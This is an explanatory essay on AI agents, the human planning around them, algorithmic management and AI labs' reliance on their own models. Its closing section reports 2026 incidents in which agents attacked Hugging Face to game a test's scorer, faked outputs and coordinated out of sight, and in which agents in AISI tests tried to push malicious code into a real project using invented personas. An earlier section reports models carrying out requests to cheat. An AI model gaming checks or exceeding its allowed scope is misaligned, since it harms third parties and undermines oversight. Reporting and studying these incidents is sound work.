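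People often adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which can make any tool seem to raise output. The economists therefore matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active at the same time a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately.

They also applied the method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on how much code people submitted. Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of 23 per cent, compared with 109 per cent for supervised agents. Even if the whole Docker rise came from busy people adopting it, a bias of that size would not explain most of the gain from agents.

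The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | Output with all three, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
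| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The cumulative gain in commits is about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent when supervised agents are added, and 180 per cent when independent agents are added too. The gain falls to about 30 per cent at release. That figure covers only autocomplete and supervised agents, because independent agents can't release software themselves.

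The totals are also sums of separate effects. The economists measured the effect of autocomplete on developers who adopted it in 2022 and the effect of agents on developers who adopted them in 2025, so nobody observed one group become 180 per cent more active.

The averages give a lot of weight to people who program only occasionally. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers, who had been making fewer than one a week. They rose by 62 per cent among the most active quarter, who had been making about 21 a week, and this figure is probably a better guide to full-time professionals.

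The effect on releases also varied between tools. People who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, released 29 per cent more, but releases barely changed for people who used the supervised agents from GitHub or OpenAI. Claude Code may be better, or more skilled developers may have chosen it.

Extra code can also create work later, because somebody has to understand and maintain it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) reports that Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. Sarkar's six-month check on reversed changes could easily miss this added complexity, because teams reverse a change when it breaks something but may put up with code that works and is hard to follow.

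Even released software may not attract users. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent, although the number with ten or more probably rose too, since 14 per cent of 100,000 is more than 21 per cent of 50,000.

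Demirer, Musolff and Yang can't tell whether the new apps were worse or people had no time to try more of them. Either way, a firm gains little from writing more software unless somebody chooses a product that people want.

### What the human stages hold back

To explain why the gains shrink, the economists modelled software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with more effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, like extra spectacle frames without lenses. The higher it is, the more easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort.

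They estimated an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. They also estimated that a small increase of 1 per cent in one stage's output raises the next stage's output by 0.75 per cent. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 ÷ A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The first column below gives the measured effects of autocomplete. The second applies the formula stage by stage to the measured rise in lines of code, and the third does the same for an unlimited supply of code.

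| | Measured | Predicted | Predicted with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | – | unlimited |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

Once a tool has more than tripled the amount of code, unlimited code would raise releases by less than another half a percentage point. The same model implies that if people got twice as much done at all five later stages, with no extra code, releases would rise by 44 per cent. A firm that already produces much more code with AI should therefore try to speed up reviewing, combining and releasing the work.

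The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting two numbers to five measurements of autocomplete, and the economists call it suggestive. It also describes a time when people did all of the later stages. Applied to supervised agents, the formula underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds. The economists think this is because agents help with those stages directly. Independent agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits, which also suggests that they contribute at a later stage.

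So the elasticity doesn't show that these stages need a human planner. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI isn't good at them. A developer who prepares a release by hand does essential work, but much of it is operating rather than planning.

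### Agents outside software

People who aren't developers now use coding agents too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses OpenAI's own data on Codex, the company's coding agent. It reports that the number of users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of office work. It compares two products from the AI company Perplexity: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that can break a task into steps and carry them out. When people gave both products nearly the same first request, Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

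People's later messages to Computer were more often about verifying or extending the work, while with Search they more often had to arrange the next step themselves. People were dissatisfied in 1.3 per cent of requests to Computer and 2.9 per cent of requests to Search. The researchers estimate that matched tasks took 36 minutes with Computer and 269 minutes for a person using Search alone.

In the researchers' model, delegating to an agent takes more effort at the start but less for each step. For example, if explaining a task to an agent takes 10 minutes and each step then takes 1 minute of attention, while doing the work with a search tool takes 4 minutes a step, the agent saves time on any task with at least four steps. This gives people a reason to combine small jobs into one large request, and the researchers found that people did give Computer more such requests. The requests also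 drew on a broader range of expertise and more often crossed the boundaries between occupations.

Comparing the same request on both products is better than comparing people who chose different products for different work. But people had some reason to ask twice, and if they usually turned to Computer after Search had disappointed them, the pairs would include unusually many tasks that Search did badly. Some of the researchers also worked for Perplexity, which sells both products.

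### Who stops whom?

During those 26 minutes, the agent paused to involve the person more often than the person stopped the agent. Jeremy Yang reports in a post about the study that Computer paused for the user in 38 per cent of sessions. It asked for approval in 24 per cent and asked an open question in 17 per cent, sometimes doing both in the same session. Users stopped Computer in only 3.7 per cent of sessions, close to the 3.4 per cent for Search.

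Yang concludes that people largely trust Computer to finish once they have started it. An equally good explanation is that they have stopped watching. Computer runs about 47 times as long as Search, so people stopped it about 43 times less often per minute of work. Someone who starts an agent and goes to lunch can't stop it, even if she doesn't trust it. Cockpit research on complacency suggests that people will watch agents less as the agents become more reliable, but a low rate of stopping doesn't show whether people are complacent or have correctly judged that nothing needs stopping.

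If people aren't watching the agent, their main chance to step in is when it asks them a question. This works only when the agent recognises that a decision matters. A developer can require approval before every payment, for example, but it is harder to write a rule that makes the agent ask whether it has understood the question.

Alternatively, people can approve the plan before the agent starts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers examined how people's involvement in each stage affected their trust and the results.

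The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily misjudged how much to trust an agent when its plan looked plausible. For example, the plan "find the cheapest flight, enter the passenger's details, pay" looks complete, and a reader may not think of the baggage fee until she sees the price on the payment page.

Such approval may achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of an agent's plans are sound, and that people approve 95 per cent of the sound plans and 80 per cent of the faulty ones. About 27 per cent of the approved plans would be faulty, compared with 30 per cent without review. The firm would also have some reason to think it was safe, because a person had approved every plan that went ahead.

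People can therefore catch different mistakes when they approve a plan than when they approve individual steps. The retailer's data scientist could see from a plan that the agent intends to study the wrong group of customers, but she would have to look at the data to see that half the records are missing. The experiment supports keeping people involved in both stages, at least for tasks where a mistake costs money. Participants in the simulation lost nothing when they approved a bad payment, though, and people might read more carefully when the money is their own.

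### How many agents can one person direct?

People can also direct another agent while one is working. In the experiment in *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), developers completed 60 per cent of their tasks correctly with an agent and 25 per cent with a copilot, an assistant that leaves more of the work to them. They spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with the copilot. They didn't finish sooner with the agent, because its working time brought the total to 27.9 minutes, but they could have spent the roughly 15 minutes of waiting on something else.

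By these figures, a developer who starts another agent whenever she has to wait could keep a little over two agents busy (27.9 ÷ 12.5). She would complete nearly five tasks an hour instead of about two, but would have no time between them. If she needed 3 minutes to remember where she was whenever she returned to a task, she would complete fewer than four an hour.

These sums assume that agents wait until she is free. At the rate Yang reports for Computer, about four out of ten agents running at once would interrupt whatever she was reading for another agent to ask a question or request approval. Hancock warned that every switch of control between a person and a machine burdens the person, and here she would also be switching between unrelated tasks.

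Longer tasks reduce the number of switches, and they are becoming more common. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for work that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This figure counts requests, so it doesn't show how often the agents succeeded.

Suppose an agent works for eight hours, and the data scientist then needs 30 minutes to read the result and set the next task. She could direct about 17 agents, but would do nothing else all day. She would also read each result a day after defining the task, with 16 others in between. A firm that wants her to notice wrong assumptions in the results would be wise to give her fewer agents.

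Developers aren't reliable judges of whether working with agents saves them time. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in large software projects. The developers estimated that Cursor had made them 20 per cent more productive, but tasks took them 19 per cent longer with it. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The misjudgement is more likely to persist, because better agents don't make people better at timing themselves. Somebody who directs ten agents may feel very productive while the agents' work piles up unread.

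### Which planning do people keep?

In all of these products, a person still makes the first request, but people have largely stopped breaking it into steps themselves. Computer does this for its users, and independent coding agents find the relevant code and plan their own changes. Some developers still do this part of the planning. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* also describes an observational study by Kumar and colleagues, in which 19 developers used Cursor on 33 problems. Some gave the agent the whole problem at once, while others divided it into simpler tasks and worked through them with the agent.

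Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) conclude in *More Than Productivity?* that agents move developers away from implementing code and towards the decisions that come before it. This fits the idea that people plan and machines execute, although people also consult agents about those decisions.

In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a second study with Sarkar, of developers at 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Messages to the AI about architecture, the overall design of a system, rose by 52 per cent, and messages about reviewing code rose by 51 per cent. Melas-Kyriazi, who writes for Cursor, takes this as a sign that the developer's job is shifting to managing the AI's output. But these messages are requests for the AI's help, so the increase could mean either that developers spend more time on design and review or that they have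 started to hand over that work too.

The shift is also smaller than it looks, because messages of all kinds rose by 44 per cent per user. If both figures count messages in the same way, a company where architecture made up 10 per cent of messages at the start would have ended at about 10.6 per cent. The change in difficulty is clearer, with complex requests growing by 68 per cent and simple ones by 22 per cent. This growth came four to six weeks after better models appeared, apparently because people needed time to find out what else they could hand over.

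People seem to stay involved in the work as they gain experience with AI, even when they delegate more ambitious tasks. Anthropic (2026) reports that people who have used Claude for longer attempt higher-value tasks, and that the share of use in which people and the AI work together rose slightly.

People still decide whether to merge or release software, partly because the products leave that decision to them. An independent agent can open a pull request, but the usual workflow requires somebody to review it. The data can't show whether people would keep this decision if they could easily give it up, or whether they examine the code before approving it.

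Nearly all of these figures describe people who chose to use agents, often early, and kept using them. Measures of regular use probably miss people who tried an agent, found it useless and went back to working by hand. Matching adopters with similar developers corrects for some of this selection, but not for people's reasons for adopting a tool. The firms that sell agents also hold most of the data and decide which questions outsiders can study with it. A trial that randomly assigned agents to some of a firm's teams would avoid the selection problem, and if the firm did not sell agents, it might also avoid the sellers' control over the data.

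Logs also don't record the planning that people do elsewhere. About 61 per cent of the requests that opened a conversation with Cursor's agent were to write code, and only some of the rest were for a plan. A developer who plans at a whiteboard with a colleague and then tells the agent exactly what to build would appear in those records as somebody who didn't plan.

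## What happens when machines do the planning?

A developer who sketches a design on a whiteboard and hands the coding to an agent is still the planner. When a ride-hailing driver works, software assigns her passengers and she does the driving. Researchers call this arrangement, in which machines plan and people execute, algorithmic management. It is already common, and it spread through workplaces before AI agents did.

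### How software manages people

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to control work. It starts from an older theory in which employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers. Software can direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending actions, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by replacing or rewarding them.

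Many of their examples come from Uber. In the studies they reviewed, Uber's software assigned a ride without showing the driver where the passenger was going, so she couldn't judge whether the trip would pay. It could also queue her next ride before she finished the current one. She could pause the queue, but it restarted once she logged back in and accepted another ride. The company recorded how sharply she braked and accelerated, and the software suggested when she might need a rest. If three passengers in a row said they had felt unsafe, it pressed her to go home.

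Penalties can be automatic too. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, hid the profiles of people who had not worked for 30 days, so clients could no longer find them.

Taylor's machinists also followed someone else's plan, but they could at least read their instructions and understand their purpose. Kellogg and colleagues found that workers often cannot do this with an algorithm. In Amazon's warehouses, software put items wherever there was space instead of keeping similar things together, so workers had no way to find anything when the system broke down.

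A plan may be good even if people can't understand the reasons for it. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used software to decide which messages the counsellors should answer first. In the software's analysis, the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. With the new order, volunteers reached high-risk texters in 39 seconds instead of 120.

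The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, first published in 2025, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm used software in at least one of these ways. The figure averaged 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40 per cent in Japan.

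The definition is very broad. It includes software that only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock might count, and the software need not use AI. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of managers reported tools that give instructions, such as allocating shifts or tasks, but only 35 per cent reported tools that evaluate people. Across all six countries, 14 per cent reported software that helps to punish poor performance. Employers seem much more willing to use software to assign work than to evaluate workers.

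Sixty per cent of managers who use these tools said the tools improved their decisions, partly because they had more information and autonomy. Nearly two thirds also had at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28 per cent) or that they couldn't follow the software's reasoning (27 per cent). The survey did not include the workers. Software that gives a manager more autonomy may take it away from her staff, since the employer still sets the software's goals.

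### When workers depart from the plan

At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that doing so slowed packing. Sometimes the packers had information the software lacked and had a better solution. In other cases they were avoiding a complicated arrangement, for instance by taking a larger box.

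The original software tried to fill each box as fully as possible and did not account for how workers would react. The researchers designed a version that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those. The field experiment in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Among the packages the new version targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

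The software may be wrong to prescribe the tightest box, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose packing a tight box takes 50 seconds, or 70 if the worker gives up and fetches a larger one, while starting with the larger box takes 52. If three workers in ten give up, the tight box takes 56 seconds on average, so the software should prescribe the larger one unless the extra cardboard costs more than the four seconds saved are worth. A manager who looked only at the packing times might blame the workers for a fault in the plan.

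Operators can also hide their departures from the plan. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software listed which customers salespeople should approach, but not why. The salespeople earned commission and often disagreed with the software, so they only pretended to follow it, and the company eventually fired many of them. If sales are poor in a case like this, the firm can't tell whether the recommendations were bad or nobody acted on them.

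Managers also depart from the plan. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a second-hand newsletter account, describes managers who bypassed software for assigning their staff. They complained that it recommended staffing cuts after a brief dip in package numbers and moved workers away from urgent areas. Amazon decided to enforce the software's plans more strictly. The managers evidently had information that the software lacked, but the account doesn't show how often their own plans were better.

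People's reasons for departing from a machine's plan would matter. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Overrides could do harm when managers were under pressure from others or had poor incentives. Strictly enforcing the plan would prevent both helpful and harmful departures from it.

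Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tried blocking overrides selectively in a field experiment on the prices of 32,000 products in 12 countries. An algorithm predicted which of the price changes that people proposed would perform worst, and the researchers blocked some of those. If this arrangement were permanent, people would correct one algorithm and a second algorithm would determine which corrections to accept.

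### Asking for a result

In algorithmic management, an employer deliberately uses software to plan other people's work. A person using an AI agent can hand over the planning without meaning to, by asking for a result instead of a series of steps.

If the retailer's data scientist asks an agent only why customers aren't coming back, the agent has to break the task into steps, put them in order and decide when it has done enough. The order can affect the answer, because an agent that looks at prices first and finds a plausible explanation may never look at late deliveries.

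The longer the task, the more of these choices the agent makes. If each step can reasonably be done in three ways, a five-step task has 243 possible versions and a ten-step task has 59,049. If the request settles four of the choices, the agent still chooses among 3 versions of the short task and 729 of the long one. A person could write a longer request, but this uses some of the time she hoped to save. She also can't specify in advance a step that depends on what the agent finds along the way.

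Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people and an agent shared decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

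On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. That is close to "humans plan, machines execute", but Claude still made nearly a third of the planning decisions. Claude took about 16 actions per user message when it made most of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions.

These percentages count every decision equally, although choosing what to build matters more than choosing when to stop testing it. They also leave out sessions where nobody exchanges messages with the agent as it works. Anthropic acknowledges that such use is substantial, and agents probably do more of the planning in those sessions.

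People who knew the subject got more out of the agent. Sessions by users the model rated as novices ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or above. The comparison allowed for the type and value of the task. Being a programmer mattered much less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent. However, the model inferred expertise partly from whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went well for other reasons might have made its user look more expert.

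### How much of their own research do AI companies hand over?

AI companies have the newest agents and strong reasons to use them, so their own research is a good place to look for machines that plan. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index rates each kind of work on the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

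In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at the fourth or fifth of the six levels, AL3 or AL4. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. AL4 accounted for 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None was at AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as the level where the AI would identify the problem itself, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

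An AI that "leads" therefore plans how to reach a goal that somebody else has chosen. The person may supervise it only lightly. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any moment. Software checked every action before it took effect and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reached a person. Researchers presumably also look at their own agents' output, but the company-wide checking is almost entirely automatic.

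OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, states that people "still set our research priorities" and decide which ideas and findings are worth following up and whether to release a system. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

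OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence about who plans, because OpenAI measured the amount of text. If an agent writes a 200-word plan and then 20,000 words of code and results, planning is about 1 per cent of its output, even if the agent did all the planning.

Agents soon needed less help. A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which covers March to October 2026, estimates how often they completed tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. They may have done better at monitoring than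 launching partly because monitoring mostly means comparing a run with what somebody expected, whereas launching one involves more choices.

All these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. It plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor such figures. Until they report, outsiders can do little more than argue about what the published numbers mean.

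One such argument is about productivity. According to a summary by gentic.news, the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If the poll and this guess were both right, AI progress would already be nearly twice as fast as before. But staff may have overestimated their gains, as the developers who used Cursor did.

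### An AI as shopkeeper

A researcher who supervises an agent can usually recognise a bad plan. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave Claude more freedom in 2025 by letting it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. People set the goal of making a profit. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and Andon Labs staff did the physical work at its request.

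Anthropic reports that the shop in its experiment, Project Vend, lost money in its first month or so. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist. It could do most of a shopkeeper's individual tasks, but it often did them without regard for profit.

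A later phase used newer models and gave Claude better records of what each item cost. Claude also had to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thought these procedures helped more than a second AI acting as chief executive, which approved most requests for lenient treatment of customers. Claude was still willing to sign a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until somebody pointed out that American law bans such contracts.

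Taylor wrote procedures so that operators had fewer decisions to make. In the shop, people wrote them for the planner, Claude, and they worked for a similar reason. Claude no longer had to remember to check the cost while a customer was pressuring it. One small shop with friendly customers can't show how an AI would manage a real business, and the models have improved since then.

### Does choosing the goal stay human?

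Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes employees doing more planning as they gain experience. New staff fix a button when somebody tells them it is broken. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic reports that Claude still performs much worse when it must use judgement to choose goals.

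That gap may be closing. The gentic.news summary describes a comparison of the next steps that people and models chose in research sessions. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing which project to start, and the figures again come from Anthropic. But if people still choose the goals only because they are better at it, this trend is a reason to expect them to stop.

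People who expect the choice to stay human usually argue instead that it depends on the owners' values. Suppose the retailer could win customers back with discounts that would ruin some of its small suppliers. An AI could predict the sales and the bankruptcies, but data can't settle how much the suppliers should count. Somebody also has to answer for the decision, and an AI agent can't pay damages or go to prison. The managers in the OECD survey who worried about unclear accountability had seen what can happen when software makes a decision and nobody has taken responsibility for it.

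This argument is convincing for a firm's highest goals but weaker for the rest, because most goals are means to another goal. The retailer wants profit, so it wants its customers back, so it wants to know why they left, so it wants a study of late deliveries. Only the first of these goals depends mainly on what the owners value. The others depend largely on predictions about what will serve the goal above, so a machine can take over setting them as its predictions improve. However, a choice like the one about suppliers can arise at any level, so somebody has to notice it. Responsibility doesn't guarantee control either, because a director can be legally responsible for a goal that she approved without examining, which leaves the real authority with the machine.

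Competition gives firms a reason to let machines do more of the planning. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more. This follows Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose people's choices and reviews take 20 per cent of a project's time, and machines do the other 80 per cent ten times as fast as before. The whole project then goes about 3.6 times as fast, or 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08). A rival that also halves the time people take, by letting a machine make some of the choices, goes about 5.6 times as fast as the original pace.

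In this example, the machine's speed can make up for choosing worse projects than people do, up to a point. If 60 per cent of the projects that people choose are worthwhile, the rival completes more worthwhile projects as long as its own share stays above about 39 per cent. The threshold is higher if a bad project does damage as well as wasting time. Where mistakes do little harm, competition could shift the choice of goals to machines while people are still better at it.

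A firm that would rather keep the choice with people may not be able to do so alone. Similarly, Anthropic thinks that if only one company paused AI development, this would mainly change who is ahead.

There is less evidence for the competitive argument than for the pressure behind it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports handing its research priorities to a machine, though both have had strong reasons to move fast. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of the direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would direct as much work as at least 100 people do now. They could still choose its overall purpose, but they would have time to choose very few of the intermediate goals.

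## Do agents stay within the plan they are given?

Someone who chooses only the broad goals of a project relies on agents to stay within limits that nobody has fully written down. If the retailer's data scientist asks an agent why customers are leaving, she probably won't think to tell it not to send them a mass email.

### Why instructions have gaps

Some gaps in a plan exist because nobody foresaw the situation, and others because a rule would take more time to write than it would save. Suppose a rule takes five minutes to write and saves an hour in one task out of 200. It saves an average of 18 seconds per task, so it is worth writing only if the plan will be used for at least 17 tasks. Even a planner who could foresee everything would therefore leave out many rare situations. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and employment contracts nearly always are.

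A human analyst fills most of the gaps with norms. She knows not to wake customers, although nobody has told her. Where the norms are unclear, she may hold back for fear of losing her job, or she can ask.

An AI agent has only part of this. It has learned a great deal about human norms from its training text, and developers train it further to respect them. It has no wage or career to lose, although developers can penalise bad behaviour during training. It can ask questions, as Perplexity's Computer often did, but only if it recognises that there is something to ask.

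*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. It argues that for current AI systems this zone includes nearly everything that safety training and system instructions don't forbid. It calls for agents to stop and ask when a request is technically allowed but ambiguous in its context.

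### What people request when they can be vague

A planner may also leave a gap in the plan on purpose. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them. The results were almost the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants.

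| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Through a machine, with example data they chose | About 50% |
| Through a machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with rules, a person had to write an instruction such as "report a two as a six". With the dial, she could ask for profit and let the machine misreport the numbers. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because people did not have to see themselves as dishonest. The dial also had five settings between its extremes, which made it easy to cheat a little, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

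In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human and once for a machine. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. Across this dice experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions that asked for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. Machines carried out about 60 per cent in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the dice experiment.

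About 15 in 100 instructions in the dice experiment asked for full cheating. At these compliance rates, human agents would carry out between four and six of those 15, and machines about 14. A firm that replaced its clerks with machines could therefore have more dishonest work done even if its managers did not ask for more.

The researchers also tested warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Even the ban usually did not eliminate cheating. A ban also works only if somebody has foreseen the particular kind of dishonesty, so the problem of gaps remains.

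The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all four, so the rates for machines are out of date, but the results for people who gave vague goals depend much less on the model.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

These machines did what dishonest people asked. In the summer of 2026, agents did things that nobody had asked for.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what led to the attack. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they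 did anything else. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way, so the task was impossible for many agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and worked together for days on ways to get a pass mark.

These agents departed from the plan despite the threat of failing. They expected a scorer to read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, as the salespeople in an earlier example did when they pretended to follow their software. OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read the records. METR found faked outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests of the technique.

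The agents also began to manage one another. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Nobody at OpenAI had put it in charge. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

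At most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack, although more than half of those on the message board did. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

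Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people who urged the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

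Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. We can't infer from these rates how the same models behave elsewhere. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the safety filters, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible within the rules, though some agents went out of bounds even with a correct prompt. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and advice online that later agents found and used.

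AISI's instructions had a gap. OpenAI describes a prompt that listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI meant everything outside the simulation to be out of bounds. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. A professional security tester would almost certainly have known to do so without being told.

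### Does it help to spell out the limits?

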